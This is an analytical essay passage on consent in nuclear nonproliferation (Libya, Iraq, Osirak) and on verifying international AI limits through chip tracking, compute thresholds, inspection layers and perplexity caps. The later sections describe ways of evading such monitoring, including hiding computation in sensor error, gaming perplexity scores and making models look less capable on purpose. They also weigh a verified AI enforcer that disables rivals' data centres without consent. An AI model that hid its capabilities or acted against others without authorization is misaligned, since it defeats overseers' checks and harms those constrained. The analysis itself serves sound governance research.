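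The superpowers' collusion matters because a threatened state can often turn to its enemy's rival for help. South Korea and Taiwan had no such alternative. The Soviet Union also restrained its own customers. In 1986 it cancelled the sale of a 440-megawatt power reactor to Libya. Pauly attributes this at least partly to Mikhail Gorbachev's worries about proliferation. Coe and Vaynman also find support for their theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it.

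One objection is that many countries never wanted a bomb. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016) quotes Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." A government that believes this needs no superpower to hold it back. Fonseca is a weak example, because his own navy was running a secret enrichment programme at the time, but his reasoning applies well enough to dozens of countries that never started one.

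Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers could coerce the few holdouts only because most states complied voluntarily, under a bargain they found acceptable. The remaining dispute is about how many of these states would have complied without the threat of coercion. Coe and Vaynman believe that the nonproliferation regime has substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had doubted.

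It is hard to tell from the number of threats whether states consented under pressure. Pauly finds at least 21 occasions on which states threatened sanctions or force to enforce non-proliferation, which is few for a treaty with about 190 members and more than half a century of history. But a few punishments might have been enough to deter other states, and a government that forgoes nuclear weapons out of fear looks the same as one that has no interest in them.

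The theory therefore doesn't show that the typical member was coerced. It suggests that willing members benefit when unwilling ones are coerced, because each can give up the bomb more safely if its neighbours have to do the same. The willing members' support for the system is real, but they can't consent on behalf of the states it was used against.

### Libya's "own free will"

Libya belonged to the NPT and was secretly trying to break it. In March 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, Libya opened secret talks with American and British intelligence officers about its weapons. That October the CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, intercepted the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. They told the Libyans privately instead of announcing it. On 19 December Libya said it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles,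 and would admit inspectors. Its foreign minister declared that it had decided this "with its own free will".

President George W. Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, credited the invasion of Iraq with Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes. Pauly thinks the threat of force was necessary but not enough. Libya went on importing nuclear equipment for months after the invasion. When American troops captured Saddam Hussein five days before Libya announced its decision, Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's ruler, nearly backed out. He feared that admitting to the weapons would give the United States a reason to attack, and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, had to reassure him by telephone.

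A threat works only if the target believes both that it will suffer for refusing and be spared for complying. In what Pauly calls the assurance dilemma, steps that make the threat more believable, such as putting an army on the border, often make the promise to spare the target less believable.

Libya's government decided for itself to abandon its nuclear weapons programme, and knew what it was giving up. It could have refused and lived with sanctions, hoping that the United States would not invade another Arab country after Iraq. In return for agreeing, it got relief from most American sanctions and, in 2006, full diplomatic relations. This was a bargain, but Libya made it soon after the invasion of Iraq, so "free will" overstates how freely it chose. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids treaties procured by the unlawful threat or use of force. It would have been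 little help to Libya anyway, because Libya had announced a decision rather than signed a treaty, and the NPT already prohibited it from building a bomb.

The other side could also undo the bargain much more easily than Libya could. By September 2004 the equipment from Libya's main supplier, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, had left the country, and Libya had only promises in exchange. In June 2006 Britain signed a joint letter with Libya in which each country pledged not to use force against the other's territorial integrity or political independence.

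Less than five years later, Britain, the United States and other countries bombed Libya during an uprising against Qaddafi. The Security Council had authorized force to protect civilians, whereas Israel had acted unilaterally at Osirak. But the bombing continued until the government fell, and rebels killed Qaddafi in October 2011. Pauly regards the intervention as a breach of the assurances Libya had received. He surveys the memoirs of American officials who debated it and finds that the 2003 bargain hardly came up. President Obama recalled that a few younger staff members worried that countries like Iran might conclude they needed nuclear weapons for protection.

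Within days of the first air strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the disarmament deal had been a way of making Libya defenceless before attacking it. North Korea had already tested two nuclear weapons, so Libya's fate cannot explain why it built them. It also had a strong motive to publicise a lesson that justified keeping them, but that lesson may still have made it harder to persuade North Korea to give them up.

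Governments don't automatically stop accepting limits on their nuclear programmes when one such bargain goes badly. Iran accepted strict limits in 2015, four years after Qaddafi's death. Pauly finds this puzzling, and explains it partly by US efforts to separate nuclear sanctions from other disputes and hold back opponents of a deal. But the United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, which gave Iran its own reason to distrust the next offer.

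### Iraq's acceptance of Resolution 687

Iraq had less choice than Libya. A US-led coalition had just driven its army out of Kuwait when the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 687* on 3 April 1991, by 12 votes to 1 with two abstentions. The resolution required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 km, hand its weapons-usable nuclear material to the IAEA, and declare it all within 15 days. Inspectors could choose which sites to visit, which ordinary safeguards had never allowed. The Los Angeles Times (1991) called the terms some of the strictest in the history of surrender.

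In the resolution, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to consent, deciding that it "shall unconditionally agree" not to acquire nuclear weapons. A formal ceasefire would begin only when Iraq gave notice that it accepted the resolution. Iraq did so on 6 April, and the Council's president recorded the acceptance as "irrevocable and without qualifying conditions".

Iraq made clear that it was accepting the resolution unwillingly. The speaker of its National Assembly called the resolution unjust and said there was "no other choice than to accept it", according to a chronology by the Institute for Palestine Studies, *Saturday, April 6, 1991*. In its letter of acceptance, which the United Nations circulated, Iraq complained that the Council was denying it a free choice about its border with Kuwait.

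Under the definition above, this was consent in form only. The government entitled to consent did agree to the measures, but refusing meant continuing a war against an army that had just beaten it, and it could not later withdraw its acceptance. The arrangement was still lawful. The Council had authorized the war because Iraq had invaded Kuwait, so Article 52 did not apply. The Council was also acting under Chapter VII of the Charter, which lets it bind a UN member without its consent. Iraq had accepted that power when it joined the UN in 1945, and in that sense had consented to the procedure, though not to the measures it later produced.

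### How inspection can expose a state to attack

Iraq then spent years obstructing the inspectors, and most outsiders assumed it was hiding weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers another explanation, that inspectors who see enough to verify an agreement may also see enough to help an enemy.

They model two states, one that might arm in secret and one that wants to be sure it doesn't. An agreement saves them the cost of an arms race or a war, and this saving, S, can reward the first state for complying. In each period, secret work costs that state k and succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth G more to it than being caught and punished. If the work fails, monitoring detects it with probability τ. Leaving out a discount for the future, the state has no reason to cheat as long as

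[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. If λ is 0.1, k is 1, G is 60 and S is 10, monitoring must catch at least 44 per cent of failed attempts. If the weapon is more valuable and G is 90, monitoring must catch at least 78 per cent.

Satellites and spies can sometimes detect cheating without any help from the monitored state. The great powers limited their battleships after the First World War without inspections, because nobody can hide a battleship under construction. Where satellites and spies aren't enough, inspectors have to gather the rest. But inspectors may also learn where a base is weak or how a ruler is guarded, and the more they learn, the more tempting an attack becomes. This puts an upper limit on transparency, τ, beyond which the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned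 to attack than keep the agreement. If that limit is below the level needed to deter cheating, no agreement is possible, even if both states would gain from one.

In Iraq the two limits were far apart. Iraq had hidden a large programme before, so only very intrusive inspections would have satisfied the United States. But the United States was also trying to have Saddam overthrown. He lived in palaces big enough to hide weapons work, and the security service that had concealed the weapons also guarded him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites that could hide weapons work but also mattered to Saddam's safety.

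Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections, and that the 2003 war would not have happened. The first claim is more convincing than the second, because Iraq readmitted inspectors in late 2002 and the United States invaded anyway. Pauly quotes President Bush as saying in April 2002 that he had made up his mind that Saddam had to go.

Better-designed inspections can reduce the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realized that it did not want Soviet officials in its factories. For the 1987 treaty, American negotiators devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a plant was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

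Another remedy is an outside monitor that reports only whether a state has complied. This is roughly the IAEA's role, but it works only if the inspected state believes that everything else the monitor learns will stay confidential, and Iran now says it does not believe this. In *Is the U.S. about to 'cheat' on the Iran nuclear deal?*, Vaynman (2017) had already applied the argument to Iran's military sites, where wider access would make verification easier but could endanger the country's security.

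### The cheater's dilemma

Fear of spies doesn't explain everything that Iraq did. In the summer of 1991, it secretly destroyed its chemical and biological weapons, along with many of the records that could have proved it had done so. According to *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020), the sanctions would then stay if Iraq went on denying everything, but admitting more about its old weapons would confirm that it had lied, and the sanctions would probably stay anyway.

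Saddam could not fully control his officials. In August 1995 he ordered them to cooperate completely, but they still behaved as if they had something to hide, according to the Belfer Center's summary of a seminar by Braut-Hegghammer. Some feared that disclosures would anger him even if he had authorized them.

That month Hussein Kamal, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors. Iraq quickly released boxes of documents, which it had planted on his chicken farm so that he would take the blame. They showed, among other things, that Iraq had loaded biological agents into bombs and missile warheads. The release convinced Western governments at the time that Iraq was very good at lying, though in 2004 the CIA judged that it had been a genuine attempt to come clean.

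Pauly objects that this account puts too much blame on Iraq. Under Resolution 687, the ban on Iraqi exports was to end once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. But in March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. The following year Congress made Saddam's removal official policy. Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998, and American and British aircraft bombed it that December.

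The two explanations fit different years. Braut-Hegghammer's works best for the early 1990s, when Iraq still hoped that disclosing the right amount would get sanctions lifted. By 1998 it had good evidence that no disclosure would be enough. An agreement made under duress might still have become something like a bargain if Iraq could have ended the sanctions by complying. The United States removed that possibility while continuing to demand compliance.

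### Whether inspections and strikes form one scale

Refusal would have had worse consequences in some of these cases than in others. Osirak differs from all of them because Israel bombed the reactor without asking Iraq for anything.

| Case | Likely cost of refusing | Could the state stop the measure by refusing? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NPT accession | Less nuclear trade | Yes |
| South Korea and Taiwan | Loss of American protection | Yes |
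| Libya, 2003 | More sanctions, perhaps an invasion | Yes, unless it was invaded |
| Iraq under Resolution 687 | More sanctions and renewed war | Yes, as it did in 1998 |
| Osirak, 1981 | Nobody asked | No |

Even Iraq, which had almost no freedom to refuse inspections, could still keep inspectors out and accept the bombing. Inspectors need somebody to let them in, show them records and answer questions. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country without needing an Iraqi government's consent. Coe and Vaynman cite its work as proof that complete inspection of Iraq was possible, but it was possible because an army had occupied the country.

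Pressure varies in degree, but inspection and attack are different kinds of action. Inspection requires the constrained party to decide to accept it, even if under pressure, while bombing requires no such decision. Threatening an attack belongs on the same scale of pressure as sanctions and broken alliances because it is a way of getting that decision, but the attack itself does not.

An enforcer may use both inspections and force, and its record with one affects the other. A government that admits inspectors to avoid being bombed has made a choice only if admitting them will make it safer. Libya's government was overthrown eight years after the country disarmed, and Iraq was invaded twelve years after it destroyed its weapons. The next government to receive such an offer can reasonably ask whether consenting would make it safer.

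## Whether AI can be inspected as nuclear material is

A state or firm that accepts a limit on AI will want to know that its rivals are keeping to it too. IAEA inspectors can often tell whether a state is keeping to nuclear limits, because nuclear material has a measurable mass and leaves traces. Inspectors of AI would have to check chips, data centres and the models trained in them.

### AI chips and fissile material

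Specialized chips are the part of AI most like fissile material, since training a leading model takes thousands of them and few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that three firms make the memory they need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Monitors could therefore follow every new chip from factory to data centre, and governments could halt production at any factory they could not monitor.

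Chips already sold are harder to account for. Public data connect 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the others, but that about a million might still be missing.

Inspectors would also learn less from finding the chips than they do from finding uranium. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so a state's large stock is grounds for suspicion. Most AI chips are used for civilian work, such as writing software or answering customers' questions, but the same chips could be used to train a dangerous model.

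Inspectors would therefore have to know what the chips were doing. The IAEA can seal a store of plutonium and come back months later, because the owner loses little by leaving it alone, but an owner can't use chips while they are sealed. Chips also keep no lasting record of their past calculations unless someone makes them keep one, whereas the plutonium in North Korea's samples still showed when the country had reprocessed its fuel.

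### Models that inspectors can't count

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. Removing uranium from a store leaves less than the records say should be there, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

A hidden model still needs chips to run, but far fewer than were needed to train it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) concentrate on projects that use thousands of chips. They concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even at a smaller scale.

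Inspectors who find hidden plutonium can remove it, but nobody could be sure of removing every copy of a trained model. Inspectors therefore have to catch a forbidden training run before it finishes.

### Data centres and enrichment plants

Large data centres are easier to find than many enrichment plants. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably detect sites that use more than about 10 megawatts. That is enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Such a site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building.

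Smaller data centres are harder to distinguish from other buildings. One with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Checking every candidate would take an enormous amount of work, because the world has somewhere between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, compared with 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts.

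The 10-megawatt figure comes from one study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every one below it. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that a state trying to hide a site could make it much harder to find, and they don't rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Enrichment plants are easy to hide too. In November 2026 the IAEA still didn't know exactly where Iran's newest one was. But if inspectors get inside a building where somebody has enriched uranium, they can detect it from particles on the walls. They couldn't learn from the walls of an empty data centre which models its owner had trained there.

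### A training threshold and a significant quantity

The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, 8 kg, is based on how much a bomb needs. The usual equivalent proposed for AI is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four draft agreements that would ban runs above such a limit. One sets it at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, which suggests that people know little about how large a run must be to be dangerous.

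The choice also determines whether inspectors could enforce the ban. The table assumes that each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum.

| H100s at a hidden site | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

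A site that satellites would probably miss could break a limit of 10²⁴ in a month, but breaking a limit of 10²⁷ would take a very large site or a very long time, and either would give inspectors a good chance of detecting the violation.

A high limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but it would not stay adequate for long, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. If the requirement fell threefold each year, a limit set at 10²⁷ would have to drop to 10²⁴ in a little over six years to keep covering models of the same ability. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not fallen nearly as fast.

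Small sites could also work together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) considers leaving small groups of chips unmonitored because none could complete a large training run alone. It warns that progress in distributed training, which splits a run between sites, may make such exemptions unsafe.

Counting operations has also become a worse guide to what a model can do. According to the research group Epoch AI, when the EU drafted its AI Act, 90 to 99 per cent of training computation went into pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now get much more of a model's ability from later stages and from data generated by other models, and the official counts often leave out the computation these use.

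More fundamentally, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that other experts can check against objective standards, while no comparable test can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

### Which IAEA tools would carry over

Some of the IAEA's methods do not depend on radioactivity. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states and looked for equivalents for model development and for computing hardware. Krawec judged the feasibility of each by how difficult it would be technically, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would be willing and able to introduce it, and how soon it could start. Krawec does not argue for or against creating an IAEA for AI.

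Krawec discusses three of the tools in detail:

- **A database of public information** rated high. The IAEA's own version gathers news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts correct the automatic labels. Independent researchers could build one for AI, including patents and chip shipments, without anyone's consent.
- **Voluntary reporting** rated medium. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for example about exports of uranium ore. AI developers already publish "system cards" describing a new model's abilities and risks, and they could add reports of misuse or the results of outside audits.
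- **An inventory of hardware** rated low. Data-centre operators would confidentially list their chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment, as nuclear operators list their material. This would require an international body with the power to demand the lists, and there isn't one.

These ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, so they are a poor guide to how much cheating it would catch. Public information and voluntary reports would have done little to expose Iraq's programme in the 1980s, because Iraq neither published nor declared anything about it. The inventory is closest to the accounting that IAEA inspection depends on, and its low rating is due more to the lack of an institution than to a technical problem.

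Krawec also recommends copying the IAEA's practice of comparing information from different sources. A false inventory would be easier to catch if shipping records or satellite images contradicted it.

### Checking a large training run

An inventory would show which chips a company had but not what it did with them. The RAND paper is one of the more detailed proposals for finding out. A "prover", such as a company or a state, tries to show a "verifier" that it has kept the rules. The rules apply only to projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. One version of the process would work as follows:

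1. The prover declares every large project, including the model, data and code, preferably in a form that keeps them secret.
2. The verifier repeats selected parts of the declared work on a small, separate group of computers that both sides have secured. The results should match.
3. The verifier runs agreed tests on the model, for example to see whether it would help someone make a biological weapon.
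4. Power meters and other sensors at the data centre give an estimate of how much computation the chips did in total. The verifier compares this with the declared work, and a large difference suggests a secret project.
5. The verifier looks for undeclared data centres, using intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers.

The fourth step resembles the IAEA's material balance and has the same weakness at large plants. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 H100s running for 90 days do about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If the sensors are accurate to within 5 per cent, the prover could hide about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in the error, which is more than the strictest draft agreement allows for a whole training run.

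Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, any of which could in principle check compliance by itself if fully developed. The layers are the sensors, security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff. The technical layers could do most of their analysis without revealing the secrets involved, although a government might still distrust chips or devices made by a rival.

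According to Baker and colleagues, determined cheats could probably get around all three technical layers until there is substantial progress in research and infrastructure. They list what is missing:

- For the chips, engineers still need well-tested open designs for the security features, and manufacturers would have to adopt them.
- For the intercepting devices, nobody has shown how to analyse the traffic well enough to confirm that a cluster ran only the declared work.
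- For the sensors, researchers need better estimates of how much power a given task should use, and tests for code and data designed to fool a partial repeat of the run. Engineers also need to produce tamper-proof enclosures.
- All of them need funding, pilot programmes and people who try to break them.

The three human layers need much less preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but many of the technologies have not yet been built or tested.

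Work since then has addressed parts of the list. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that repeating a finished model's declared work can give a bit-for-bit identical result if the verifier knows the relevant details of the hardware and software. This makes the second step more reliable, because a cheater can't blame a mismatch on random noise. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes how to check that a finished model matches the record of its declared training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record all data entering or leaving a cluster, but the design is still only schematic.

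Security features built into chips seem further from being usable on large training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that current features are better suited to checking a single chip than a full frontier training run.

### Limiting ability by perplexity

Even a complete record of a training run would not tell inspectors whether the model was too capable. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring this more directly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) he argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the text has N words or word fragments, and the model gave probability pᵢ to the one that actually came in place i, then

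perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Perfect prediction would give 1, so lower is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

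Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's losses and offered to work on shared measures, but said that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not measure what models learn from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches them to solve problems and write code. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, the other two are that a developer can change its score by changing how it trains the model or formats the test, and that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

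The summary gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* about OpenAI's graph, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little despite almost three years of progress between them.

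Gaming is a bigger problem for inspection between rivals. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. It would give every word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would satisfy any limit. Auditors would notice this trick at once but might miss subtler ones. To find those, they would have to read the company's training methods and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

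A company under a perplexity limit has a reason to make its models look less capable than they are, and failing a test on purpose is generally easier than cheating to pass one. A state can lie about how much plutonium it has, but it can't change how much the material weighs.

Comparing scores between companies is a smaller obstacle. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses its own internal source code as the test text. Anthropic also uses its own code, so the two companies' scores are not directly comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test. They support the proposal despite its faults, because it would slow progress and companies could amend it later. That is a reasonable case for a standard among companies that want it to work, but a treaty between rivals would need a measure that still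 works when one of them tries to defeat it.

Larsen and colleagues also point out that companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit stopped them from using them in larger runs. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly.

### If verification stays weak

One response to weak verification is to inspect more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), would have monitors continuously check how chips are used at declared sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, its monitoring would start at the computing power of 16 H100 chips, which fit in two ordinary AI servers. Inspectors would therefore have to visit universities and small companies as well as giant data centres.

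*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to check limits on AI research itself. Such limits could slow the discovery of methods that need less computation, and so keep a limit on training useful for longer. But to check these limits, inspectors would have to monitor what researchers were working on. As in Iraq, that much access could expose unrelated secrets, so even a government that had broken no rule might refuse it.

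*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI. The pause can last as long as each country gains at least as much from cooperating as it loses from the monitoring needed to deter a secret project. As computing power grows, a secret project can reach the paused frontier faster, which leaves less time to respond. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation can last just under 19 months.

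A government that expects to lose its chance to respond has a reason to act alone while it still can. Israel argued that it had to strike Osirak before the reactor contained fuel. For AI, the deadline would be the end of a training run, because the developer could then copy the model and move it. Poor verification would make that deadline hard to identify, so a nervous government might act much too early or against a project that was following the rules.

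Force would not solve the problem of finding hidden sites either. A government could most easily bomb or sabotage the large data centres it already knows about, including those open to inspectors. A secret project in an unknown building would survive, as would any copy of a model that somebody had already moved.

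## Which precedent a verified-AI scheme would follow

A formally verified AI could check data centres for an international inspectorate, or it could break into a rival's data centre and shut it down. A proof could cover either task, so whether a scheme resembles IAEA safeguards or the strike on Osirak depends on what the enforcer has agreed with the parties it constrains.

### Six tests

Six questions bring out the differences:

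- Prior agreement: did the constrained party accept the measure before the enforcer applied it?
- Authorization: did a body with recognized authority over the constrained party approve the measure?
- Equal limits: does the enforcer accept the restrictions it imposes on others?
- Benefits: does the constrained party get anything in return?
- Monitoring or disabling: does the enforcer only watch, or does it also stop things from working?
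- Appeal or exit: can the constrained party challenge a decision or leave the arrangement?

The table applies these tests to the two nuclear precedents and to four imagined schemes. In the first, a treaty inspectorate uses verified AI to check the data centres of member states. In the second, a coalition also restricts states that have not joined. In the third, the UN Security Council orders states to stop certain AI work and authorizes somebody to enforce it. In the fourth, one laboratory or state disables its rivals' computers on its own initiative.

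| Scheme | Prior agreement | Authorization | Equal limits on the enforcer | Benefits in return | Monitoring or disabling | Appeal or exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Yes | Yes, under treaty | No, five states keep their weapons | Nuclear trade, neighbours' restraint | Monitoring | Arbitration, or withdrawal on three months' notice |
| Osirak, 1981 | No | No | No, Israel was outside the NPT | None | Disabling | Only a complaint afterwards |
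| Treaty inspectorate | Yes | Yes, under treaty | Depends on the treaty | Depends on the treaty | Mainly monitoring | Depends on the treaty |
| Coalition constraining outsiders | Members only | Members only | Depends on the coalition | Mainly for members | Both | Outsiders can join but have nothing to leave |
| Security Council mandate | Only to the Council's powers, on joining the UN | Yes | No, permanent members can veto action against themselves | Not necessarily | Either | Only by persuading the Council |
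| One laboratory or state | No | No | No | None | Disabling | None |

Prior agreement and authorization matter most for the comparison. An enforcer that uses force or sabotage against another state's AI programme without either is doing what Israel did at Osirak. The other tests are more about whether a scheme is fair, and the IAEA doesn't pass all of them. An AI treaty could set more equal limits than the NPT, for example by applying the same ceiling on training to every member.

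States could also agree in advance that an inspectorate may switch off a member's chips after a violation. This would go well beyond safeguards, since IAEA inspectors may not even operate a plant's equipment, but unlike an air raid, it would have the state's prior consent.

A Security Council mandate would have more authority than a coalition's decision, because nearly every state has accepted the Council's powers by joining the UN. The Council has already used those powers to make general rules about dangerous technology, as in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. However, the United States and China, where the leading AI developers are based, can both veto the Council's decisions, so it is unlikely to act against the developers closest to building dangerous systems.

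A laboratory acting alone would have an even weaker legal case than Israel did, because the UN Charter's right of self-defence belongs to states. A company that broke into its competitors' computers would be committing a crime in most countries.

### Where Dalrymple's coalition fits

Dalrymple expected a group to run his Open Agency Architecture. In his 2022 post, he gave a "founding coalition" the job of setting the system's time limit. He also wanted the switch to his approach to benefit every member of an "implementation-adequate coalition", presumably one strong enough to carry it out. Such a coalition need not include everyone the system would constrain.

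Dalrymple's roadmap, which Kolly and Segerie published in 2023, started with laboratories and moved on to governments. After some early research, the leading AI laboratories would formally agree to invest more in the architecture, ideally by 2025 and no later than 2028. An international consortium would then take over building it by 2029. He thought the work would suit many companies and countries, each contributing what it did best, as with the International Space Station. He contrasted this with the Manhattan Project, which concentrated on a single product.

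Kolly and Segerie thought the laboratories would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year. One of them later reviewed the plan and thought international coordination seemed an even bigger obstacle than before. ARIA later decided to stop counting on an international consensus, so the roadmap is better evidence of what Dalrymple intended than of what anyone will do.

The consortium would resemble a treaty organization for its members, who would have joined voluntarily, helped to write the specification and voted on whether to deploy the system. But a treaty can't impose obligations on a state that hasn't accepted them, however many other states have. A consortium of 150 countries would find it easier than a consortium of two to shut down a data centre in a non-member country, but it would have no more right to do so.

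The bargaining procedure doesn't solve this problem by itself. Suppose plan A gives each of two members 6 points and takes 8 from an outsider, while plan B gives each member 5 and takes nothing from the outsider. A solver that counts only the members rejects B, because both of them do better under A. If the solver also counts the outsider, both plans are Pareto-optimal, and the choice depends on the bargaining rule and how much weight the outsider gets.

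Dalrymple recognized that somebody would have to decide who gets a strong bargaining position, and suggested leaving that to citizens' assemblies or elected representatives. Giving outsiders a place in the calculation would probably produce a fairer plan, but it wouldn't amount to their agreement, since a government can be counted as a stakeholder in the solver and still refuse to accept the result.

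His plan therefore fits best in the table as a coalition constraining outsiders. It would become a treaty inspectorate if every country with significant computing power joined, or if the system acted only on members' territory. In the second case, it could no longer stop a dangerous project outside that territory.

### Whether proof could replace consent

Someone who wanted to go ahead without the outsiders could argue like this:

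1. The system provably stays within its specification.
2. The specification only prevents catastrophe.
3. Nobody has good grounds to object to preventing a catastrophe.
4. The enforcer therefore doesn't need anyone's consent.

Dalrymple doesn't argue this and wants stakeholders to vote before deployment. But the argument is tempting, because people usually fear that a powerful enforcer will abuse its position, and a proof seems to rule that out.

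The proof is about a model of the world, so the system will stay within its specification only if the model is good enough. Andrew Dickson, a critic of relying on formal verification for AI safety, points to the Perseverance spacecraft, which landed on Mars in 2021. The guarantee for its landing software covered the software's internal workings, but not the landing itself or a software failure caused by a faulty transistor.

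The 2025 essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a model can leave a lot out as long as what it includes is true. For example, a model may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. A proof can safely rely on this vague prediction if the temperature does stay below 50. Engineers can also add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a cautious backup system if they diverge.

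This is a good answer for a machine in a factory but a weaker one for an enforcer, whose model would have to cover governments trying to defeat it. A monitor might detect that a government was behaving unexpectedly only after the enforcer had disabled that government's data centres.

Such a proof could be hard to produce under Dalrymple's own safety requirement. A plan must keep the risk of harm below an agreed limit even under the worst probability distribution in the model. Suppose the limit on the risk of nuclear war is one in a thousand, and the experts can't rule out a 2 per cent chance that a nuclear-armed state would start one if it lost its data centres. The plan to disable them would fail because its worst-case risk would be 20 times the limit.

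The enforcer could get its proof by removing the pessimistic distributions over the target's behaviour from the model, but the target would have little reason to trust that judgement. A state that had agreed to the scheme would be much less likely to retaliate, so its consent would make the system easier to prove safe. A proof would be hardest to get when the enforcer wanted to use it in place of consent.

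The specification would probably also do more than prevent catastrophe. Most of Dalrymple's requirements are prohibitions, but according to Kolly and Segerie, some would describe the pivotal process that the system has to carry out. Dalrymple also wanted to secure some minimum benefits, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. Many people would welcome that, but it is an economic policy, which governments disagree about.

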